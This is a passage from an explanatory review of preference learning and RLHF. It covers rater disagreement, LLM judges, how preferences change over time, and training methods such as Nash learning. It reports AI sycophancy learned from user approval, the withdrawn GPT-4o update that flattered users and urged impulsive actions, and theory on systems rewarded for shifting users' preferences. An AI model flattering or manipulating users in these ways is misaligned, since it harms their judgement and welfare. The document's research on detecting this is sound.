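The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from differences in what people like, since factors such as length, difficulty and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of them. This is evidence against treating every dissenting vote as an error. But the researchers inferred the causes from the text, so a rater who skimmed a long answer and missed its best point would look like someone who prefers short answers. Two answers to the same prompt also nearly always differ in length. When three of the researchers labeled the same pairs independently, they agreed only moderately.

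Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on these data favored one answer about as decisively on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. This happened even when the models were trained on every individual judgement instead of the majority vote.

Raters' traits explain only some of the variation in their ratings. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. These and other traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. Features of the request explained 27%. The researchers point out that traits could not have explained much more, because most of the variation was between requests. Even so, asking a rater more questions would reveal much more than knowing the rater's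 age and politics.

### Three ways to get a 60 to 40 split

Suppose someone asks an AI system about a worrying symptom. Answer A is thorough, answer B is soothing, and 60 of 100 raters call A "more helpful". At least three different populations could produce this result:

| | Same choice when asked again | Split when asked "Which would you rather receive?" |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: everyone leans toward A and picks it 60% of the time | 52% | 60 to 40 |
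| Two groups: 60 people firmly want A and 40 firmly want B | 100% | 60 to 40 |
| Two readings: everyone would rather receive A, but 40 people take "helpful" to mean "comforting" | 100% | 100 to 0 |

A reward model fitted to the original choices would put A 0.4 points ahead in all three cases, but the right response differs. If the disagreement is noise, a developer can collect more votes and go with A. If it comes from two groups with different preferences, the developer has to decide whose preference counts or give different users different answers. If it comes from two readings of the question, the question needs rewriting.

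Repeating the question identifies the first population if people don't remember their earlier answers. It can't separate the other two, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" will answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria.

Giving everyone a definition would not work as a test. If the instructions said that "helpful" means "thorough", all 100 raters would pick A in both the second and the third population. The disagreement between the two groups would disappear from the data, but 40 people would still want B. Real populations are also likely to mix all three explanations, and researchers would need to repeat the comparison several times per person to see who has a firm view.

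### Whether AI raters are more consistent

A language model used as a rater can answer the same question thousands of times, so researchers can run tests on it that would be impractical with people.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings. In the last set, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

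In nearly all models and sets, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were too large to come from a single ranking with independent noise. Holding the wording and order fixed did not remove the violations, so variation in wording or order does not explain them.

Chawla and colleagues then tried a model with up to five rankings, each with a fixed probability of being drawn. For each choice, the model draws one ranking and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to its scores, with some chance of picking at random instead. This resembles Regenwetter's argument that people's preferences are always transitive but change between occasions. When fitted to four-fifths of the pairs and tested on the rest, the model in most cases predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking did, and it improved most on half-lives and the car dilemmas.

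Several rankings don't always mean several sets of values. City populations have one correct order, yet fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers took about three rankings. Two of them put Denver, the 19th-largest US city, in third place, and the most common one put it 41st. Multiple rankings also don't explain all the violations, because the tests found some in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task where the best fit used essentially one ranking. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across items could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

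Yagubyan tested a simpler kind of instability by having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two older and smaller OpenAI models, compare the same answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common verdict. Two runs would disagree with each other more often than that, since either could be the exception. About half of the 29 questions were nearly stable. On the least stable question, 56% of verdicts differed from the most common one, which was possible because the models could also declare a tie.

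The test was hard because both answers to each question were good. Their order also varied at random, so some of the reversals may reflect a preference for one position. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' output reduced the rate to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. The majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of 50 about 95% of the time.

### What this means for replacing human raters

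Random instability is a smaller problem with AI raters than with people, because a developer can repeat a comparison cheaply and the model's last answer doesn't affect its next one. But a majority vote over repeated comparisons shows only one model's usual answer to one set of instructions. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two models' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions.

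A rater that gives the same scores every time can still rate badly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each. The models gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of answers, but their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine people, who agreed with one another almost perfectly. The answers came from a tiny, outdated model, so stronger judges might do much better on more typical answers, but the example shows why developers have to check agreement with people separately from consistency.

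When people disagree, it matters which people a language model agrees with. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their model to human choices in the car dilemmas. The most common human ranking, with a weight of 59%, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, favored doctors and executives instead. Google's Gemma 4 31B used a single ranking, similar to the first. If it replaced human raters, it would look more consistent than they do, partly because the second view would be missing.

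## Studies over time and of deployed assistants

Training data record what people preferred when they made their choices, but other people may use the resulting system for years. In that time, preferences can change for ordinary reasons, and using the system may also change them. Retesting people after a few days would detect little of either kind of change.

### The same people two years later

The participants in PRISM, the dataset of scored conversations collected in 2023, also wrote two to five sentences about how they wanted AI systems to behave. About two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026, *PRISM-X*) brought back 530 of the 1,500 participants, showed each person their own 2023 statement, and asked whether it still reflected their preferences. Ninety-two percent agreed or strongly agreed that it did.

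In the meantime, the share of participants who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. Kirk and colleagues also used a language model to pick out the specific wishes in the statements and group them by theme. Only one theme, the wish for personalized guidance, became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

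The 92% who agreed that their old statement still held probably understates how much people had changed. Participants could also edit their statements, and 47% did. Since only 8% had not agreed, at least 39% of all participants agreed with their old statement and then changed it. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, but the average edit was 121 characters, about a sentence in a text of two to five sentences.

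Showing people their own words also encourages them to agree. Agreeing takes one click, whereas disagreeing means admitting to a change of mind and perhaps explaining it. In Wu's experiment on choice blindness, some people who were told they had chosen an answer they had rejected defended it. Participants could instead have written a new statement before seeing the old one, and independent judges could have tried to match the two. Another check would be to show some participants a stranger's statement. If 85% of them agreed with that too, the 92% figure would be weak evidence that individual preferences last.

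### Why general statements may be steadier than ratings

A wish such as "be accurate and don't lecture me" is compatible with many different choices, so someone can hold it for years while changing her mind about what counts as lecturing. A general statement also summarizes many occasions, so chance influences on any one of them matter less. Averaging answers to several political questions made Americans' views look steadier for a similar reason.

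The returning participants' judgements of particular conversations were much less consistent than their statements. Each participant talked to four models side by side, then ranked them and scored each from 0 to 100. The model with the highest score came first in the ranking only 69% of the time, even though participants did both in the same sitting. Their behavior matched their stated preferences even less. The model that a participant spoke to first, or wrote to most, was the stated favorite only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

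General statements were also a poor guide to these judgements. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, values, statement and four conversations, and asked it to rank the models as that person would. It identified the participant's favorite 40% of the time. A better model might be more accurate, but people with the same general wishes can easily disagree about which of four conversations satisfied them.

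PRISM-X tests only indirectly whether individual ratings stay the same over two years, because nobody asked the participants to score their old conversations again. Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model on the 2023 ratings. The first learned from everyone's ratings pooled together, and the second also learned a separate code for each participant. They then compared both with the original model and with models that received a description of the user in their instructions.

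| Model | Chosen as best first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% |

Training on ratings from 2023 clearly helped in 2025, so some of the information in them still applied. But people's own old ratings added little to everyone else's. After full conversations, the personal version scored only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. Individual tastes may have changed over the two years, or the original ratings may have been too noisy to reveal them. Most people may also like the same things, or the method may have learned little about each person. Repeating the test a few weeks after collecting the ratings would help show whether changing tastes explain the result.

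### Whether using AI changes whom people turn to

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied a choice that AI use might change. In two experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with a stranger. They were then assigned to one at random, regardless of their choice. After five minutes of text chat, they said which they would prefer next time. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. After exclusions, 944 people remained in the combined analysis.

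Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI for the future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues call this *path dependence*, meaning that earlier experiences shape later choices. The direction of the change depends on what one compares, however. Their participant counts give the starting points:

| Assigned partner | Chose AI before the chat | Chose AI for the future |
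|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% |

Most of the gap therefore comes from people who moved toward humans after talking to one. The experiments are evidence that a short conversation can change a later choice, but weaker evidence that a short one with an AI draws people toward AI overall. Shi and colleagues mention that some participants may have answered strategically, hoping to get the opposite of what they asked for.

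Participants rated AI support above human support only if they had chosen AI. Shi and colleagues had a language model code the AI's replies for empathy and found no difference between replies to people who had wanted an AI and replies to those who had not. If that coding is accurate, similar replies received different ratings because of a choice made beforehand. A reward model given only the conversation would treat this difference as taste or noise.

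Shi and colleagues' last study, run with OpenAI, lasted 28 days. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the study, they said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI and, separately, whether they would choose to do so with a human.

| Topic of the daily chats | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
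|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Across all 981 participants, the changes were small by the usual standard (Cohen's d, the change measured in standard deviations, was 0.12 in each direction). All three groups used ChatGPT daily for a month, but the group that kept to non-personal topics hardly changed, so familiarity with the product does not seem to be enough to cause the shifts. Compared with that group, both other groups shifted significantly toward AI, but only the personal-topics group shifted significantly away from humans.

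The table shows that 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group already favored AI at the start, though random assignment should have made the groups similar. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce such a gap. Most of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or failed to meet the study's requirements, and people who disliked discussing their problems with a chatbot may have left the personal group more often. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the initial answers, but that adjustment may not remove every difference between those who stayed and those who left. They also note that participants reported whom they would choose, which may differ from whom they actually turned to.

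These changes could occur without any change in what people want. After talking to an AI, participants in the short experiments thought it offered much more emotional support than they had expected (d = 0.91). Someone who has always wanted support may have learned that an AI can offer it. Whether people's wants or their expectations changed matters for deciding if the change is a problem, but a reward model trained on the earlier choices would be out of date in either case.

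*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant has stronger effects on people when it has information about them. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The control group's assistant had no information about them. Another group's assistant received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third group's received a summary of a long survey they had filled in. People felt closer to the AI with each session (d = 0.19) and found it more competent and useful, but personalization didn't affect any of these trends. Nor did it significantly affect regret, self-reported disclosure or willingness to accept impossible suggestions. Participants noticed the personalization, so a failure to notice it doesn't explain the null results.

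One difference appeared after the first session, when both personalized groups were less inclined to take the AI's advice (d = −0.35 and −0.41). The assistant with memory had nothing stored yet, so the instructions telling it to personalize may have caused this. By the end, Akbulut and colleagues report, the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the survey group had not. But every group talked to an AI, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of spending five days answering questions about relationships.

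### What people choose and how they fare

If people reward an assistant for agreeing with them, training on their choices will produce more agreement, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared what people choose with how they fare over several weeks. They instructed GPT-4o either to affirm the user's views, to stay neutral or to challenge them.

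In one study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with all three versions, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering one, compared with the 33.3% expected from an even split. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

In another, 1,364 people were divided at random among the three versions and a group with no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. Compared with the neutral version, the flattering one had these effects:

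| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap between seeking advice from AI and from friends and family | 0.19 | Yes |
| Lower satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 | Yes |
| Less time with other people | 0.03 | No |
| Feeling less understood by other people | 0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |

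Satisfaction dropped from 5.70 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale. If satisfaction follows a bell curve in both groups, a random member of the flattery group would be less satisfied than a random member of the neutral group about 56% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered this measure only as exploratory. They chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because flattery should matter most there. Its effects across ordinary conversations could be smaller.

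The results suggest that an immediate choice can favor an assistant that leaves people slightly worse off by another measure. They don't show this for any individual, because different people took part in the two studies. A participant who preferred the flattering version might have been unaffected by it. Satisfaction is also self-reported, so the studies don't establish which measure, if either, reflects welfare.

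PRISM-X offers more direct evidence about training. Kirk and colleagues had a language model grade the assistants' behavior from 1 to 10. The versions trained on participants' ratings scored 0.50 points higher than the others for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for acting like a friend, and 0.46 higher for specificity. They also wrote longer answers, and each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen.

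Flattery accounted for only part of their appeal. With length held constant, each point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more points on the 100-point preference scale, and each point of specificity with 4.88. Multiplying these figures by the changes in behavior gives about 1.1 points for sycophancy and 2.2 for specificity. These are correlations, so the true contributions could differ, but they suggest that the training made the assistant both more useful and more flattering. A developer who sees only the higher rating cannot tell how much of the increase came from each.

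### Judging an answer after using it

People can also lower their opinion of an answer after acting on it. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompted users to rate a chatbot conversation just after it ended. It prompted them again when they opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

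Trust changed in 40 of the 71 cases, and in 32 of these it fell. The average drop was 0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). Relevance changed more often, but in both directions, and no measure except trust changed significantly. With five measures and eight people, the result for trust could easily be due to chance. The second prompt also asked whether participants would now rate the conversation differently, which may have encouraged them to find fault.

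The participants' explanations are more useful than the averages. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. She presumably wanted accurate information all along, so her judgement of the answer changed but her preference didn't. Collecting more comparisons immediately after reading would not have caught this error, because nobody had checked the answer yet.

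### When the system can change the score

In the RLHF objective, the reward model stays fixed while the language model changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe what can go wrong if the person whose preferences the reward represents changes too. They extend the standard model of reinforcement learning by giving the person a *cognitive state*, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function, which scores the system's action at each step, and these actions can move the person from one state to another.

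Suppose Ann asks an assistant for feedback twice, and it can give either balanced or flattering feedback. At first she scores balanced feedback 5 and flattery 2. But one flattering reply gives her a taste for it, after which she scores flattery 10 and balanced feedback 1. The total then depends on whose preferences count:

| Feedback given | Scored by Ann as she is at each step | Scored by Ann as she was at first | Scored by Ann after the change |
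|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced twice | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Flattering twice | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

A system trained to maximize the sum of the scores Ann gives at each step will flatter her in both replies. Flattery gets a lower score on the first reply, but it changes her so that she scores the second one higher, for a total of 12 points. Serving her present wishes both times earns 10. Giving one reply of each kind earns 7 if the balanced reply comes first and 3 if it comes second. The system doesn't need to intend any manipulation, since training only has to reinforce the behavior that earns the most points.

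If training considered only one reply at a time, it would favor balanced feedback, 5 to 2. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple setting with two cognitive states and one irreversible change. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change, because the initial loss happens only once while the gain continues.

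Shortening the horizon doesn't fully solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that takes later effects into account has an incentive to avoid it. Language models are also a less clear case than Ann's example suggests. Most RLHF scores one answer at a time, so it does little to reward planning to change the user over several conversations. But raters judge an answer after reading it, and Carroll and colleagues argue that training can therefore still reward answers that win raters over through flattery, an air of authority or hidden information.

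### Why none of eight goals solves the problem

Carroll and colleagues considered eight goals that a developer might give such a system:

| Goal: maximize the score given by... | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each step | Rewards changing the person, as with Ann |
| The person's preferences at the end | Rewards it even more (20 against 10 for Ann) |
| The person's initial preferences | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
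| The preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve on those preferences, and can still cause unwanted change |
| The preferences at each step, while leaving their development unchanged | Often allows only doing nothing |
| The present preferences, one step at a time | Allows clickbait and prevents useful planning |
| One set of preferences named as correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
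| Every set of preferences the person could have, each of which must find the result at least as good as doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

A system that scores outcomes only by a person's initial preferences can still change those preferences as a side effect of pursuing them. It has no incentive to change them, because it ignores any new preferences when scoring outcomes. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The assistant encourages him, and he becomes one and hates it. Because the assistant still scores outcomes by his original ambition, it keeps encouraging him however unhappy he is.

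The last goal in the table avoids this by giving every version of the person a veto. It can permit some influence, such as teaching that a person would welcome both before and after. But the veto can also prevent the system from doing anything, as in another example. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would score them −100, but if the system shows him some, he becomes a believer and scores each further one 100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the total from converting him is positive from the third step onward. Under the veto, the original Bob objects to any exposure, so the system can only do nothing.

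That sounds right for conspiracy theories, but the same numbers could describe a student who dreads mathematics and would come to love it after a first lesson. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the numbers. A goal that depends only on the numbers must treat both cases alike, so it will either permit the conversion to conspiracy theories or forbid the lesson, unless someone adds a judgement about which kinds of change are legitimate.

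These counterexamples do not prove that every possible goal must fail. They also assume that the developer knows every possible reward function and how actions change them. In practice a developer would have to estimate both, which makes the problem harder. Shi and colleagues' month-long study shows that conversations with an assistant may change what people choose, but OpenAI had not rewarded ChatGPT for doing this. Showing that a system had learned to change its users would require comparing it with one trained without an incentive to do so.

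### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it was too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), OpenAI said that besides praising users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

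The usual tests before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The trial users may well have reported their reactions accurately, but people can like a model because it is sycophantic, so their approval couldn't rule out the problem.

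Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is unclear from this case how much the user ratings contributed. Measuring that would require comparing versions that differed only in whether they were trained on the thumbs signal, and OpenAI's account reports no such comparison. OpenAI also investigated itself, and outsiders could not examine the data. PRISM-X is stronger evidence that training on approval can increase flattery, because it compared a starting model with versions of that model trained on ratings.

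The case also doesn't show that ChatGPT changed what its users wanted, since they may have liked being flattered all along. Ann's assistant scores well by first giving her a reply she dislikes, whereas thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can reward flattery from the first reply.

### Leaderboards built from users' votes

Arena builds its public leaderboard from users' votes between the answers of two unnamed models. Each model's Bradley-Terry score averages over all kinds of prompts and voters.

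In August 2024, in *Does Style Matter?*, Arena described a way to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. It added terms to the formula for differences in length and in the use of headings, bold text and lists:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + effect of the style difference)

The procedure estimates the style effects and the scores from the same votes. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, a gap of 0.58 points, and A's answers are usually longer. If the extra length is worth 0.25 points, the corrected gap is 0.33, so A would win about 58% of the time against answers of equal length.

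Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Style had therefore affected the models' order as well as the gaps between them.

The correction is based on comparing existing votes rather than on an experiment, and it could remove too much or too little. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough or because it contains a step that the shorter one left out. If better models tend to include more useful detail, subtracting the effect of length removes some of their real advantage. But the four features don't cover tone, so an answer that wins by flattering the user keeps its advantage. Separating these effects would require showing voters the same content at different lengths or in different tones.

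A large advantage can remain after the correction for style, as Llama 4 shows. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in Arena. It ranked second overall and fifth with the correction. The version Meta released to the public later ranked about thirtieth. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and said that style and tone had been an important factor. However, the two versions may also have differed in answer quality, and Meta didn't release a version that differed only in tone.

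Votes also come from whoever visits the site, and visitors usually vote before they have acted on an answer. If the ranking of two models reverses over a year, the same users may have changed their minds, different users may have arrived, or people may have started asking harder questions. Arena could distinguish the first explanation from the others by asking returning users to vote again on old pairs of answers.

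## Tests of methods that drop an assumption

Researchers have designed training methods that drop one or more of the assumptions behind an ordinary reward model. Some allow cycles in people's preferences or give an answer more than one score. Another asks raters to state amounts of money as well as make choices. Most tests so far have used simulated raters or language models as judges.

### Learning which answer wins

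An ordinary reward model scores each answer separately. A *pairwise preference model* takes the prompt and both answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person would pick the first. This relaxes transitivity, because the model can represent that A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, which no set of scores can do. It also relaxes part of context-independence, because the model can learn that an answer looks thorough only beside a short one.

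Without scores, training needs a new goal, because there is no average score to raise. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a model that no other model beats more than half the time:

choose the model M that maximizes the lowest value, over all rival models R, of P(M's answer beats R's answer)

One method treats training as a game in which two players each choose a model and people's preferences decide who wins. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player could do better by switching models while the other player's model stays the same.

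If one answer beats each of the others by majority vote, Nash learning's solution is to give that answer every time. In the earlier example where 60% of raters rank the answers ABC and 40% rank them BCA, fitted scores put B first, but Nash learning chooses A. The result also depends less on which pairs raters see, since the preference model estimates each pair's percentage separately. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data the model's estimates will still be worse for rare pairs.

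### A cycle with an even solution

Suppose a third of people rank the answers ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. A model that always gives A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always gives C, and every other single answer has a similar weakness. A model that gives each answer a third of the time does better. Here is how it fares against a rival that always gives A:

| Mixed model's answer | How often | Chance of beating A |
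|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/2 (identical answers) |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The average is exactly one half. The same calculation gives one half against B or C, and so against any mixture of the three. Uneven mixtures do worse. If the model gives A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each, a rival that always gives C beats it 51.7% of the time.

Suppose the shares are 36% for ABC and 32% for each of the others. The fitted scores put A slightly ahead, so RLHF without a penalty would give A every time. If the extra raters ranked BCA instead, it would switch to giving B every time. The Nash solution would change much less, from 36% A, 28% B and 36% C to 36%, 36% and 28%. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that their solution better reflects the diversity of preferences. However, ordinary RLHF has a penalty, and the gaps between the scores are tiny. If the reference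 model gives each answer a third of the time and β is 1, ordinary RLHF would give A, B and C about 35%, 33% and 32% of the time in the first case.

A model that trains only against itself can cycle instead of reaching the solution. If A becomes common, C gains because it beats A, and then B gains because it beats C. Munos and colleagues therefore make the opponent a blend of the current model and the reference model. At each step, their algorithm calculates each answer's chance of beating the blend, multiplies the blend's probability for that answer by exp(step size × chance), and rescales. They prove that this converges to the solution of a version of the game with a KL penalty, if the model can give any answer any probability.

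### Whether an assistant should answer at random

The even mixture cannot lose on average, but that guarantee applies only before the model picks an answer. Whichever answer the user receives, two-thirds of people would have preferred one particular alternative.

Varying the answer seems harmless for a request such as a short poem, since language models already vary their answers and nobody expects the same poem twice. It is harder to accept for a question such as whether to report a friend's misconduct, where someone who asks twice could get opposite advice. Conitzer and colleagues argued that varying the answer to a controversial question may be fairer than always leaving out the same considerations. But a longer answer that covers all the sides might serve each user better, and raters would have to compare it, as a fourth option, with the other three.

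A cycle may also mean that the model lacks information. The advisor in Regenwetter and colleagues' example always wanted the meeting place closest to her last class, so her choices formed a cycle across the week. An assistant that picked among the three places at random would be right a third of the time, while one that asked where she had just taught could be right every time.

Mixtures are also less inclusive than the example suggests, because they appear only when majority preferences cycle or tie. If 51% of people prefer A to B, the Nash solution without a penalty gives A every time. A college-admissions assistant trained this way would never mention the Pell Grant if 80% of its users preferred answers that left it out. Nash learning drops the transitivity assumption, but it still counts how many people prefer each answer and doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it.

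### Tests of Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Voting theorists call this solution a *maximal lottery*. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the target of Nash learning is a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random. It cites a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to random choice. Removing an answer can still change the odds between the others. In the three-answer cycle, A and B are equally likely, but if C is removed, the lottery always picks A.

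To test the theory, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favorite color. The training data were 2,048 simulated comparisons from populations they had designed:

| Simulated population | RLHF | Method that aims at a maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 rank red, green, blue; 3 of 5 rank blue, red, green | Red nearly always | Blue nearly always |
| The same people, without green | Blue | Blue |
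| An even three-way cycle | One arbitrary color | Each color about 33% of the time |

These results match the theory and show that ordinary training software can find the solution when there are three one-word answers. They don't measure how often real preferences look like this.

Munos and colleagues tried Nash learning on a realistic task, summarizing online posts, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best of 12 variants beat the RLHF model 59.8% of the time, but only five variants won more than half their comparisons with it. One that trained only against the starting model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues say they meant the experiment to show that the method is practical, not that it is superior, because the two approaches used different learned models and had not been fully tuned. The test also cannot show whether dropping transitivity mattered, because nobody established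 that preferences between the summaries formed cycles.

### Scoring pairs without reading every pair

A preference model that reads two answers together is slow when there are many. Ranking 64 answers takes 64 readings with a reward model, but 2,016 if a preference model has to read every pair. The verdict can also change with the order in which the model reads the answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by reading each answer once and giving it a list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers per answer, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, the formula is

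P(A over B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to one. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes σ(a₁ − b₁), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer's pair of numbers can also be a point on a circle. If A is at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87), then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Longer lists of numbers can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

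Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of preference cycles in which, for example, one pair was judged on honesty and another on helpfulness. Their model predicted every test comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got 50 to 63% right. Bradley-Terry models give each response a single score, which can match at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so they could not have exceeded 67%. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the new model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Each RewardBench item has one correct winner, so these gains may come from the model's greater flexibility rather than from cycles in people's preferences.

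They then used both kinds of model to train Llama 3 8B and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which also served as the judge. These are the win rates after the third round of training, with the Bradley-Terry figure first:

| Size of preference model, training method | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Increase in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, existing method | 42.1% → 45.6% | 40.0% → 36.1% | 17% |
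| 2 billion, new method | 44.2% → 48.3% | 42.2% → 37.7% | 20% |
| 8 billion, existing method | 40.9% → 41.6% | 42.6% → 39.5% | 22% |
| 8 billion, new method | 38.6% → 41.5% | 40.4% → 39.0% | 65% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the first column, where their model was ahead in all 12 combinations of size, method and round. But its answers were also longer in all 12, and it was behind in ten of them after the correction for length. The correction might remove some real quality along with the padding, but these results still give little reason to think the richer model produced better answers.

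### Giving each answer a spread of scores

*Distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed as a response to hidden context, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version the range is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels. In both, training adjusts the ranges until they make the recorded choices likely.

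A developer can then prefer answers that few people would object to. Suppose answer A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while answer B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A wins 69% of comparisons, but its 1st percentile is about −3.7, compared with −1.2 for B. A cautious developer who ranks answers by their 1st percentile would therefore choose B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements described earlier, using the same 187 jailbreaks:

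| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious ranking | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, cautious ranking | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best result cut the number of harmful preferences from 47 to 25. This improvement came from the caution, since learning a range without using it made the results worse. In the version with score levels, caution did not reduce helpfulness, and the two-point loss came from the change of model. These figures describe how reward models rank pairs of answers. An assistant trained against these models might find other answers that the ranges describe badly.

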